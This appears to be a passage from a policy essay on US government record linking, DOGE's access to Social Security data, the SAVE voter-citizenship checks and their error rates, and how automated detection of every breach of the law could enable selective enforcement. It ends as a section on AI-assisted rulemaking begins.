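The government created the Social Security number in the 1930s so that employers could report what their workers earned. In 1937 the new programme's first regulation forbade its staff to disclose anyone's records, and Congress put the rule into law two years later. But because nearly everyone has a number, it also makes it easy to find the same person in different files. Proposals in the 1960s called for a computerised data centre, run by the executive branch, that would combine records from various agencies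 and probably identify people by their Social Security numbers. After a public outcry, hostile hearings in Congress ended the idea. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) covers this history at length because the case concerned a system that resembled the old proposal.

Congress responded with the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally bars a federal agency from sharing a person's record without their consent, even with another agency. The exceptions include "routine use", which means sharing a record for a purpose compatible with the one it was collected for. An agency must publish a description of each system of records it keeps, give the public 30 days to comment on a new use, and notify Congress. It must also keep its records accurate enough to be fair to the people in them. If information could count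 against someone, the agency should get it from that person as far as practicable.

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 added rules for data matching, which means comparing records from two or more databases to find the same person in each. An agency needs a written agreement before it gives its records to another agency or a state for matching, and the recipient may not copy or pass on the records except in narrow circumstances. The Act also says that nothing in it authorises a national data bank or the direct linking of agencies' computer systems, but this is weaker than a ban because another law could authorise either.

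These rules create administrative friction for an executive that wants to match two sets of records. Officials in two agencies must agree, and the government must publish a notice and wait a month, which gives outsiders a chance to object before the match runs. But the agency itself first judges whether a new use is compatible with the old one, and if it publishes nothing, people may not know there is anything to challenge.

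### What a link adds

A record that does little harm in the agency that collected it can do much more in another. Someone may give the tax agency her address to pay what she owes, but immigration officers who get it can use it to find her. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026) reported that the administration had taken steps to share tax records and records from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). A federal court had blocked most of the tax sharing by January 2026. Even when such sharing is lawful, some people will stop telling the truth to the agency that supplies the data, or stop dealing with it at all.

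Matching records also makes errors more serious. The Social Security Administration (SSA) records whether a person is a citizen, but an immigrant who becomes a citizen doesn't have to tell the agency until she asks for a new card or claims a benefit. Her record may be out of date for decades without affecting her. Once a state compares that record with its voter roll, the outdated entry becomes a reason to question her right to vote.

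### DOGE at the Social Security Administration

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) sent roughly ten people to the Social Security Administration, whose master file, the Numident, lists every Social Security number it has assigned. Unions and a retirees' group sued on 21 February 2025. On 20 March, Judge Ellen Hollander temporarily barred the DOGE team from accessing personal data, comparing the team's access to "hitting a fly with a sledgehammer". The Supreme Court restored that access on 6 June.

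On 16 January 2026 the Justice Department filed a correction to statements the government had made to Hollander. The law professor Vladeck, in *Correcting the Record*, counts six material misrepresentations that the filing identified, five in SSA officials' sworn statements and one in the department's own brief. The SSA says it believed its statements were true when it made them. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs in *AFSCME v. SSA*, sent the filing to the appeals court and argued that it undermined the government's case there.

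According to one correction, a political advocacy group asked two members of the DOGE team at the Social Security Administration (SSA) in March 2025 to analyse state voter rolls it had acquired. The group's stated aim was to find evidence of fraud and "to overturn election results in certain States". One of the two signed a "Voter Data Agreement" as an SSA employee and sent it to the group on 24 March. The agreement had not gone through the agency's data-exchange procedures, and the SSA has found no evidence that anyone outside the team knew of it. The agency discovered it in November 2025, during an unrelated review. In December it made two referrals to the office that enforces the Hatch Act, which limits federal employees' political activity.

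The SSA's emails suggest that the group may have wanted the team to match the rolls to Social Security data. The agency says it has seen no evidence that the group received any of that data. The government has not named the group. FedScoop's *Lawsuit seeks release of SSA records on DOGE’s voter data agreement* (2026) reports that Democracy Forward, which represents the unions, says the group is "widely suspected" to be True the Vote. True the Vote had publicly asked DOGE to audit the voter rolls in the same month, and did not respond to reporters' questions. The suspicion is reasonable, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

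Several corrections concern data that left the SSA's control. On 3 March a team member emailed DHS a locked file and copied in Steve Davis, a senior DOGE adviser, and a DOGE employee at the Labor Department. The SSA believes the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but it can't open the file and doesn't know whether either man had the password. From 7 to 17 March the team shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company whose servers the SSA had not approved for storing its data. The SSA has been unable to find out what data the team shared or whether the data are still on those servers.

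Some team members had access to personal data even after Hollander's order. One was still searching the Numident on the morning of 24 March. The SSA later gave two others new access. One never used it, and the agency can't tell whether the other did.

The government had every reason to admit less than it did in the filing, so the admissions are strong evidence. The denials are weaker evidence because the SSA based them on its own incomplete records. The SSA's leaders had not known about much of what the filing disclosed, and the government had relied partly on their sworn assurances to defend DOGE's access.

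Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, had complained months earlier that DOGE staff had copied the records of more than 300 million people to a cloud server. The copy contained names, Social Security numbers, addresses, citizenship status and parents' names, and apparently nobody was tracking who used it, according to the Office of Rep. Larson's *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing* (2026). Borges resigned in August 2025 and says the agency forced him out. The SSA's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, has told lawmakers that the agency never shared or leaked the Numident without authorisation. The January filing partly supports Borges's account of the days after Hollander's order, but it doesn't address the cloud copy.

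Borges also described an SSA executive, Greg Pearre, who refused to give DOGE a database that it wanted to share with DHS while the court order was in force. A DOGE affiliate had Pearre physically removed from the building, according to the complaint quoted in Government Executive's *DOGE officials face Hatch Act referrals* (2026). If that is accurate, Pearre was doing much of what the matching law is meant to achieve by requiring the consent of the agency that holds the records.

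DOGE also weakened the requirement for an agreement between agencies by placing the same person in two of them, because an agreement offers little protection when one official can work on both sides of it. In March 2025 Aram Moghaddassi, a DOGE engineer, was working for the SSA and DHS at the same time. He asked for access to a DHS immigration database, calling it critical for detecting fraud. Later that week he wrote to the Florida governor's office from a DHS account to ask for the state's voting data.

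Outsiders are still trying to learn more about DOGE's actions at the SSA. In July 2026 two senators called the agency's answers inadequate (Bracken, 2026, *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’*). That November American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued for the agency's communications with DOGE (Bracken, 2026, *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests*). Elsewhere in government, GAO reviewed six agencies and could not establish how far DOGE's access had gone, partly because agencies withheld records (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*).

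### How a benefits check became a voter check

Moghaddassi wanted a database called SAVE, the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements programme. Congress created it in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. For almost four decades, officials used it mainly to search immigration records, one person at a time, and each search required an immigration identifier such as an alien registration number. They generally could not use it to find people born in the United States.

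On 25 March 2025, the day after the DOGE employee sent the Voter Data Agreement, President Trump ordered DHS to give states a way to check the citizenship of registered voters and told the SSA to open its databases for these checks. The two events may be unrelated. DHS and the SSA signed a letter agreement on 15 May and launched the new system a week later.

The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes how the new version of SAVE works. A state uploads a file of voters' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, or just the last four digits. DHS passes the file to the SSA, which compares each entry with its own records and reports whether the name, number and birth date match. It also reports whether the person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead. If the state sent only four digits and there is a match, the SSA gives DHS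 the full number, and DHS keeps it. The state gets a result for each voter. If SAVE can't confirm that someone is a citizen, the state may have to ask that person for proof.

By September 2026 states had run at least 67 million voter registrations through SAVE, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026). States use SAVE voluntarily, but the administration has also sought their voter rolls directly. By January 2026 the Justice Department had sued 25 states, most of them Democratic-run, for refusing to hand over unpublished rolls that include Social Security numbers. The Brennan Center's *New SAVE Act Bills Would Still Block Millions of Americans from Voting* reports that dozens of states had refused. The states argue that the demand violates federal privacy law.

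Those numbers would make matching more accurate, because the rolls that states publish usually omit them. With them, the federal government would also have a detailed copy of rolls that the states have kept. States' possession of their own rolls is a check on a president who wants to influence who votes, and that check would be hard to restore once the federal government had copies.

### How a small error rate produces many false matches

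Matching on names and birth dates alone can produce false matches because different people can share both. Suppose a state's voter roll lists 200 women named Maria Garcia, and an immigration database lists 200 other women with the same name. That makes 40,000 possible pairs of one woman from each list. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, or about 18,250 days, about two pairs would share a birth date, even though no woman is on both lists.

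Like the tool for screening officials' memos, a better match can still produce mostly false positives if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a state has 10 million registered voters, of whom 1,000 are ineligible. A match that catches 95% of the ineligible voters flags 950 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 9,999,000, that adds 49,995 eligible voters. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 51,000 people flagged are then ineligible.

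The match in this example is right about 99.5% of voters, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.99% of them. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether to trust a flag. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Rosemary Jenks, of the Immigration Accountability Project, as being "pretty happy" with a 98% accuracy rate for a government programme. Whether her satisfaction is justified depends on how many of the people SAVE flags are citizens.

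The evidence on matching government databases against voter rolls is limited, but better than the invented example. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, had detailed data from four jurisdictions. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable, but valuable*, reported that SAVE had wrongly identified at least one in five voters as noncitizens. This must mean one in five of the voters it flagged, since the errors affected hundreds of people.

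Officials in Travis County, Texas, investigated 97 voters whom SAVE had flagged and found that at least 10% and probably up to 21% were citizens. The county had earlier said that 65 of the 97 had already proved their citizenship to another state agency. These findings are hard to reconcile, but the lower estimate is probably safer to use because it came from the later investigation.

If one flag in five is wrong, SAVE is far more accurate than the match in the example. For the same 950 correct flags, it would make about 240 false ones, or one for every 42,000 eligible voters. These errors fall largely on naturalised citizens, because SSA records are slow to register a change of status. If 500,000 of the state's voters were naturalised and all the errors fell on them, about one in 2,100 would be falsely flagged, while a voter born in the country would run almost no risk.

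When a voter is wrongly flagged as a noncitizen, the harm depends on what the state does next. Under DHS's standard agreement, states are supposed to contact the voter for proof of citizenship. A voter with a passport at hand can respond in a few minutes, but one who misses the letter may lose her registration and find out at the polling station. Several members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, had their registrations cancelled after SAVE wrongly identified them as noncitizens, according to the court that heard the League's case.

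### Three courts and one database

The League and a privacy group sued in September 2025. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the new system. She found that it violated the Social Security Act's confidentiality rule and the Privacy Act, and that the government had adopted it arbitrarily. DHS's own privacy reviews from the summer of 2025 badly hurt the agencies' case. They recorded that the new SAVE was "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act and that shortfalls in the SSA's data could cause false results. DHS and the SSA published the required notices only in the autumn, after a hearing in the lawsuit, and put most of the changes into effect without waiting for comments.

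The D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 4 September not to suspend her ruling, mainly for the procedural reason that the government had raised its central arguments only after it had lost. Judge Gregory Katsas would have excused the lateness because SAVE is an important programme that Congress requires, Law&Crime reported.

Three weeks later the Supreme Court let the system resume while the case continues. The vote was 6–3, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026). The majority relied on a 1996 immigration law under which, despite any other law, no official or agency may prohibit or restrict anyone from sending DHS information about a person's citizenship or immigration status. In the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the majority reasoned that Congress must therefore have authorised DHS to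 receive such information, because otherwise an official might have to break either the 1996 law or the Privacy Act. The 1996 law also requires DHS to answer states that ask about someone's citizenship.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that the 1996 law restrains officials and agencies, not privacy statutes. The majority called this distinction illusory because someone always has to invoke the statute. The three dissenters also thought the majority had ignored real harm to voters, according to Stella (2026) in *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*.

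The majority's argument is strong for an inquiry about one person, the kind states could make in 1996. It is less convincing for a file of several million voters, nearly all of them citizens under no suspicion. SAVE also collects full Social Security numbers and death records, which are less clearly information about citizenship. If the majority's reading survives a full hearing, the separation that Congress created in 1974 will have a large exception for one law enforcement department. The exception would not clearly extend to tax returns or medical records.

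### Before the November 2026 elections

The Supreme Court's order came too late to change the rolls much. Federal law bars most states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of an election, and by 25 September the election was less than six weeks away. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported a few days later that the administration's efforts had led to no purges large enough to matter.

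The 90-day rule works only if courts enforce it in time. In 2024 Virginia matched its rolls against lists of supposed noncitizens shortly before an election and removed some eligible citizens. A lower court ordered the state to restore the registrations, but the Supreme Court halted that order less than a week before election day (Roll Call, *Supreme Court halts order for Virginia to restore voter registrations*, 2024).

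Under a second plan, Trump ordered DHS in March 2026 to compile a "Citizenship List" of voters for each state. *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (JURIST, 2026) reported that the Supreme Court let the order proceed in August because it was an instruction from the president to his subordinates and had not yet injured the states that sued. Another judge blocked the order for the midterms in early September, according to *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid* (Rivas, 2026).

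Sooknanan's ruling stopped states from using the new SAVE, but DHS agents kept using Social Security data to look for illegal voting. Knutson (2026) reported in *DOJ partially confirms DHS whistleblower allegations in new notice to federal court* that the Justice Department told a court about the search in September, after a whistleblower had described it. The whistleblower called the work rushed and full of errors, while DHS said its staff were acting diligently and professionally. A court can shut down one system and still leave the data with people who can use them in other ways.

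These searches for noncitizen voters have found little. Antonio Gracias, an investor who worked with DOGE at the SSA, said in the spring of 2025 that DOGE had found thousands of noncitizens on the rolls of a handful of states. By the end of April he said it had referred 57 cases for prosecution, and that those people "may or may not have voted". In Minnesota, investigators subpoenaed records on about 130 people and referred one for prosecution. *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters* (Fifield, 2026) reported that the state's second-ranking federal prosecutor, a former Republican candidate for Congress, told Washington the effort was "dysfunctional".

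None of this matching needed AI, because SAVE looks people up in tables, as computers have done for decades. Agents then had the slower job of requesting voting histories from local offices and checking whether each flag pointed to a real violation. AI could do much of the reading this requires, which might clear citizens sooner but could also make it practical to open a file on everyone who was flagged.

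### The case for linking

Election officials have to keep voter rolls accurate as voters move and die. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (2025) argues that well-designed maintenance can serve both voter access and election integrity. *7 States Uncovered Noncitizen Voter Registrations as SAVE Act Debate Heightens* (Lucas, 2026) reports that at least seven states identified noncitizens on their rolls in the first months of 2026. Being registered is not the same as voting, but a state has good reason to remove any ineligible person it finds on its roll.

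The same think tank that found SAVE wrong about one flag in five still considers it valuable as an initial screen, though poor as the only test of citizenship. That seems right, because a county that gets 97 names can check each one against its own files before contacting anyone, and those names will include most of the cases worth investigating. The fraud argument is similar outside elections. An agency that pays benefits needs to know which recipients have died, and it has to get that information from other sources.

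Linking databases can also spare people paperwork. If SAVE confirms that a voter is a citizen, the state asks her for nothing more. Bills before Congress would instead require everyone who registers to produce documents, not only those whom a database can't confirm. One of these bills, the SAVE America Act, would also direct states to send their rolls to DHS for matching.

Some of SAVE's errors occur because the databases it uses are not fully linked. DHS has immigration records that could correct an outdated SSA entry. But when the SSA's file suggests that a voter is not a citizen, SAVE searches those records only if it has her immigration identifier, which election offices rarely have. Without it, she gets a letter. A more complete link would clear many of these voters automatically, but it would also bring the government closer to the single file on every citizen that Congress rejected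 in the 1960s. The officials best placed to object to the misuse of such a file would be people in Greg Pearre's position.

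## What happens when every breach of the law can be detected?

The matching that flags voters could also flag a landlord who declares less rent than his tenants report paying, or a foreign student who works more hours than her visa allows. Most such breaches go unnoticed today. Legal scholars use the term "perfect enforcement" for detecting and penalising every breach of a rule. A government that can detect every breach also has far more people to choose from if it practises selective enforcement, which means investigating or punishing only some of the people who broke the same rule.

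### Why governments enforce only part of the law

The simplest reason many breaches of the law go unpunished is a shortage of people to enforce it. The National Academies point out that if most motorists ignore a speed limit, attempts to enforce it will overwhelm the police, prosecutors and courts. Officials therefore set priorities, and legislators write laws knowing that they will. On one Maryland motorway the limit is 55 miles an hour, but anyone who drove that slowly would risk being hit from behind. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren calls strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy", because the text satisfies the activists who demanded it while most people carry on as before.

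Partial enforcement also leaves room for mercy, for instance towards a driver who is rushing someone to hospital. Juries sometimes acquit people they know to be guilty, a practice called jury nullification. In the 1850s, some northern juries would not convict people who had helped escaped slaves. Eighteenth-century English jurors often valued stolen goods at 39 shillings to spare thieves the death penalty, which applied to thefts of 40 shillings or more from a house. Juries can rarely show such mercy when a computer issues fines by post, because few of those cases reach them.

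People who break a law can show others that it should change. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) ask what would have become of Thoreau or Martin Luther King under a system that no one could disobey. Certain detection would not have stopped King, who broke laws openly and accepted jail as part of the protest, but it could have stopped people who broke the law quietly. In 1960, for example, every American state banned gay sex. If the police had caught everyone who broke those laws, few gay people could have lived openly enough to change their neighbours' minds, and the Supreme Court might not have struck down the last of the bans in 2003.

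American courts mostly let the executive decide which violations to pursue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for executions. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review such a refusal. The Court reasoned that an agency has to decide where its limited resources will do most good, and that when it does nothing it usually isn't coercing anyone. Congress can override the presumption by giving an agency guidelines to follow. The Court left open whether judges could step in if an agency abandoned its duties altogether.

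AI would weaken the argument about scarce resources, but not the one about coercion. Rozenshtein suggests that a president could then claim that he may, or even must, fully enforce every law, because Congress wrote the laws and the Constitution requires him to execute them faithfully.

### A speed limit in code

In 2013 Lisa Shay of the US Military Academy at West Point, Hartzog and two colleagues tested how software would enforce one of the simplest laws, the speed limit. They asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write software that would issue tickets based on a Toyota Prius's speed record from an hour-long commute and the speed limits along the route. The programmers were computer science students at the academy and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group had to follow the letter of the law and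 another its intent. A third worked from a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked.

Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes how some programs issued no speeding tickets for a journey, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit on the same journey. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets on that hour-long drive. The police never had more than two cars on the route and often had none.

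Much of the difference came from whether the programmers counted a long stretch above the limit as one offence or hundreds. Legislators had never needed to settle this, because an officer with a speed gun takes one reading, while the car's computer takes them continuously. The programmers also had to decide how much speeding to tolerate, since on hills the car went over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it. Afterwards the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own software. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exemption for herself, Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reported.

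A government would test its software more thoroughly than students with a two-week deadline, so real programs should differ less than the students' did. But someone would still have to set the tolerance, which determines how many people pay a fine, and that person would probably not be a legislator.

Professional baseball had a similar experience with a bigger budget. The rulebook defines the strike zone, the space a pitch must pass through to count as a strike, yet Major League Baseball took seven years to work out how cameras should judge it. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) found that the league settled on a different zone from the rulebook's, partly because umpires had never quite applied the written one. Only 8% of players and coaches wanted the machine to make every call, while more than half preferred a human umpire whose calls teams could appeal to the machine.

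Speed limits and strike zones suit automation because applying them only requires measurement. But most laws contain words such as "reasonable" that someone has to interpret. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* argues that AI could let machines enforce a much wider range of laws because it can do some of that interpretation.

### What certain detection does to a penalty

Suppose the fine for a breach is $500 and the authorities catch 2% of offenders. A breach then costs an offender $10 on average. If the authorities catch everyone, it costs $500, 50 times as much, under the same law.

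Rozenshtein argues that Congress set harsh penalties in much of American law on the assumption that prosecutors would concentrate on serious cases and ignore trivial ones. In his example, a president orders DHS to build one system that finds every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts action against each of them.

Many people would stop breaking the rule once they were sure to be fined, so the government would collect less than 50 times as much in fines. If the rule banned dumping chemicals, this drop in violations would clearly be a success. The additional fines would fall on people who can't easily comply or who never knew the rule existed.

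A legislature could respond by cutting the fine to $10, which would return the average cost to where it was. Evidence from speed cameras suggests that smaller cuts would do little to weaken deterrence. Libor Dušek and Christian Traxler studied Czech drivers who had received automatic speeding fines. Those who paid 35 euros were afterwards just as likely to keep to the limit as those who paid 70, according to Hertie School's *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers*. The police there also tolerated minor speeding, ticketing only drivers at least 14 km/h over the limit.

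New York's legislature lowered the penalty for speeding when it allowed speed cameras in New York City. A camera ticket costs $50 and adds no points, and drivers get one only if they exceed the limit by more than 10 miles an hour. But the legislature was writing a new law with cameras in mind. Thousands of penalties date from a time when officials caught few offenders, and Congress would have to amend the federal ones statute by statute. A president who found the old penalties useful could veto the changes, and his agencies could start using the new software without anyone's approval.

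### Does equal enforcement remove bias?

A speed camera measures a car's speed before it captures any image of the driver, so being white or charming can't help a driver avoid detection. In Lafayette, Louisiana, women received a larger share of the speeding tickets written by officers than of those issued by cameras. So did Black drivers, though less consistently. If the cameras caught a representative sample of speeders, the officers were not treating all drivers alike. Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can reduce this kind of bias. Rozenshtein thinks courts might even consider uniform enforcement better at protecting equality than enforcement by millions of fallible officials.

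Cameras leave some disparities in place. ProPublica found in 2022 that Chicago's cameras had ticketed households in mostly Black and Hispanic areas at about twice the rate of those in white areas. Part of the reason was the roads, since wide streets near motorways encourage speeding. Even if each ticket was correct, a $100 fine does more damage to a family with no savings.

Voters may not tolerate full enforcement. The paper Van Doren reviewed, by Browne, Gazze, Greenstone and Rostapshova, describes an experiment in which Fresno, California, used smart meters to enforce limits on watering. Automated enforcement raised the share of households the city punished from 0.1% to 14%. Violations fell by 17% and water use by 3%, but complaints rose about twelvefold, and the city cancelled the scheme. In 2015, 59% of voters in Arlington, Texas, supported a ban on red-light cameras.

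Both cities had fined large numbers of ordinary people, who could vote. Voters can therefore check perfect enforcement, but a government can avoid that check by detecting every breach but punishing only a few people for whom the public has little sympathy.

### Choosing the person first

In a 1940 speech to federal prosecutors, Attorney General Robert Jackson warned that the law books held so many crimes that a prosecutor could probably find a technical violation by almost anyone. He feared that prosecutors would choose a person they disliked and then look for an offence. Such searches have always taken investigators time, which has limited how many people they could target.

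Suppose that 800 business owners have publicly criticised the government, and that 90% of them, like 90% of all owners, break some minor rule each year. An agency that detects 2% of breaches at random will catch about 14 of these critics. An agency that detects every breach will catch all 720 who broke a rule, and can charge them all without making a false accusation. It can also decline to charge anyone who donated to the president's party. Under *Heckler*, the decision not to charge donors would be especially hard to challenge in court.

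Sorting the software's list of breaches therefore gives a person more power than compiling it would. One official may be able to do the sorting with a spreadsheet, or by instructing a model to rank cases by "public interest".

### Why selective prosecution is hard to prove

A defendant can argue that the government singled her out unlawfully. San Francisco once required permits for laundries in wooden buildings, and it rejected about 200 Chinese owners while approving all but one of about 80 others. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court freed two Chinese men jailed for working without a permit. Few defendants since have had such clear statistical evidence.

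Defendants who claim selective prosecution must prove both that the authorities spared similar people and that they did so for a forbidden reason, such as race or speech. *Wayte v. United States* (1985) concerned young men who had not registered for a possible military draft. Hundreds of thousands had failed to register, but at first the government prosecuted only those who wrote to say they refused or who were reported by others, so most of those prosecuted were protesters. The Court upheld this policy because the government could know that it would fall on protesters without having adopted it to punish them.

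Evidence of the motive for a prosecution is usually in the government's own files, and under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), most defendants can't get access to them. In that case, black men charged with crack cocaine offences showed that the defendant was black in all 24 similar cases their public defender's office had closed in a year. The Supreme Court refused to order prosecutors to hand over records because the defendants hadn't shown that prosecutors had spared anyone of another race. Defendants therefore need some of the evidence before they can obtain the rest. People facing deportation have even less protection, since the Court held in 1999 that immigrants who are in the country unlawfully generally can't use selective enforcement as a defence.

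Vindictive prosecution is a separate claim that the government brought or increased charges because someone had used a legal right. Courts presume vindictiveness in some cases, such as when a prosecutor brings a heavier charge after a convicted defendant appeals. Before trial, they generally want direct proof of the motive. James Comey and Letitia James had more evidence than most defendants, since President Trump had publicly urged his attorney general to prosecute them, but the judge dismissed their cases without deciding whether the prosecutions were vindictive.

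Complete detection might help defendants show that they were singled out. In 2019 Sylvia Gonzalez, a Texas council member who had criticised the city manager, was arrested over a petition that had ended up in her binder. She searched a decade of county records and found nobody charged for anything similar, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a lower court had been wrong to disregard this. An agency that recorded every breach would have a far more complete list of the people it had let off. A defendant would still have to meet the *Armstrong* standard to see it, unless Congress required agencies to publish the figures.

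### Tea Party groups and the tax agency

Starting in 2010, IRS staff in Cincinnati set aside applications for tax exemption from groups with "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in their names. Most of these groups were conservative critics of President Barack Obama. In May 2013, the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters published a review of 296 applications that the staff had held for signs of political campaigning, including many from groups without these words in their names. The IRS had approved 108 and rejected none. Applicants had withdrawn 28, and the other 160 had been waiting between 206 and 1,138 days.

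IRS officials told the inspector general that nobody outside the agency had influenced the criteria, and described them as a shortcut for sorting a growing number of applications. The Justice Department closed its investigation in 2015 without charges, having found mismanagement but no evidence of a political motive. A second audit in 2017 found that the staff had also used terms associated with the left, including "Progressive" and "Occupy". The agency apologised to the conservative groups that year. No one has produced an order from the White House like the list that Nixon's aide handed to the tax commissioner.

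The staff used a simple list of words to look out for, not AI. The problem was easier to expose because the auditors could read the list. But a language model could infer a group's politics from its website even if its instructions named no party or slogan.

### Visas and speech about Gaza

In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was starting "Catch and Revoke", an effort to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas. Later that month Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that he had revoked perhaps 300 visas or more. One belonged to Rumeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. Plainclothes officers arrested her on the street.

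The American Association of University Professors and other academic groups sued. At the trial in July 2025, a DHS official testified that his analysts had received about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles critics of Israel. The analysts selected perhaps 100 to 200 people by hand and sent the State Department reports on them. AI may have contributed to other revocations, but the evidence at trial doesn't show that AI was used to find the scholars whose arrests were at issue.

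Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee, ruled for the academics on 30 September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional* (2025) reported his finding that Rubio and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had misused their powers to target pro-Palestinian noncitizens, mainly for their speech. In Young's view, they had picked a few people to frighten others who held such opinions, rather than trying to deport them all, which might have caused an outcry. He also held that the policy was arbitrary because it used immigration law in a way no government had before.

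Rubio argues that Congress gave him this power. According to Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*, he says a 1952 law allows the removal of noncitizens whose presence has "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". The law says something close to that and leaves much of the judgement to the secretary of state, but that doesn't settle whether he can use the power to punish speech.

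In January 2026 Young set the policy aside and gave members of the AAUP and the Middle East Studies Association a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents both groups. Noncitizens who belong to neither did not get that protection. Both sides appealed, and the AAUP (2026) filed its brief in August.

A separate check of foreign students that spring came closer to detecting every breach. Between 10 and 20 immigration employees ran the names of about 1.3 million students through an FBI crime database and found about 6,400 matches. The government then ended thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their right to study, some over minor or dismissed charges. One student at Brigham Young University had two speeding tickets and a dismissed citation for catching too many fish. His lawyer suspected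 AI, but the process officials described in court was an ordinary database search. The government's lawyers argued that ending a record did not by itself end a student's legal status. After more than a hundred lawsuits, the government restored the records in April 2025 while it wrote a new policy.

### Mortgage records

Bill Pulte directs the agency that regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that back most American mortgages. In 2025 he asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting at least four people for mortgage fraud: Letitia James, Senator Adam Schiff, Representative Eric Swalwell, and Lisa Cook, the Federal Reserve governor in *Trump v. Cook*. All four deny wrongdoing. Schiff and Swalwell are Democrats who had pursued Trump's impeachment, and James had won a civil fraud case against him.

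The usual allegation is that someone described a house as a main or second home, which tends to bring a lower interest rate, and then used it differently. Prosecutors claimed that James stood to save about $19,000 over the life of a loan. ProPublica reported in September 2025 that three members of Trump's cabinet had each called more than one home a primary residence when taking out mortgages. They too denied wrongdoing, and having two such loans can be legal. Pulte's agency did not announce referrals for any of them.

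Pulte says that he acts on tips and would refer anyone who commits mortgage fraud, whatever their party. His agency has a duty to report suspected fraud. But his choice of whom to refer is hard to explain without politics, especially since Trump repeatedly demanded action against several of those people.

Fannie Mae announced in May 2025, a month after Pulte referred James, that it would use AI from the data company Palantir to detect mortgage fraud. No public evidence connects the software to the later referrals. Someone apparently looked up a few people's loan documents, some of which are in public county records. Software that read every mortgage application in the country could compile similar files on many other homeowners, including people nobody had thought to investigate.

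### Investigations of political groups since 2025

In April 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to investigate ActBlue, the platform through which most Democratic candidates raise money online. The White House cited findings by Republican-led House committees that people had used such platforms to make donations under false names or from abroad. The order named ActBlue but not WinRed, its Republican counterpart. ActBlue denied breaking the law.

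A broader directive followed on 25 September, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. It ordered the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate networks that organise or pay for political violence, and the IRS to make sure no tax-exempt group finances it. The administration presents this as a response to a real rise in attacks. The directive also links the violence to beliefs that many peaceful people hold, such as anti-capitalism and hostility to traditional views of the family. In December Attorney General Pam Bondi told the FBI to compile a list of groups that might be involved in domestic terrorism.

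Neither the ActBlue order nor the September directive relies on AI, but AI could considerably speed up the slow work of tracing payments among thousands of charities. If investigators used it to look for money behind violence, they would also find late filings and misreported expenses at groups with no connection to violence, and could pursue those violations instead.

A 1998 law bars the president and White House staff from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. A directive about a category of groups may well comply with that law, because it doesn't name anyone. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that officials planned to install Trump allies in the agency's criminal investigation division and reduce its lawyers' role in approving cases. Those lawyers are among the few people in a position to ask why an investigator picked one group over another with the same violations.

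## What becomes of rulemaking when AI drafts the rules and the comments?

US agencies write many of the rules they enforce. Congress might tell the Department of Transportation to make sure railways carry dangerous chemicals safely, and let the department decide how thick the tank walls must be. These regulations bind people much as statutes do, so Congress requires agencies to follow a set procedure before they issue or repeal one.

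### How an agency makes a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the usual steps for making a rule. As Aida explains in *Ticking the Boxes*, an agency publishes its proposal, takes comments from the public, and then publishes the final rule with replies to all the significant comments. To repeal a rule, the agency must follow the same steps and give its reasons for the change, according to Open Banker's *AI for Federal Rulemaking*.

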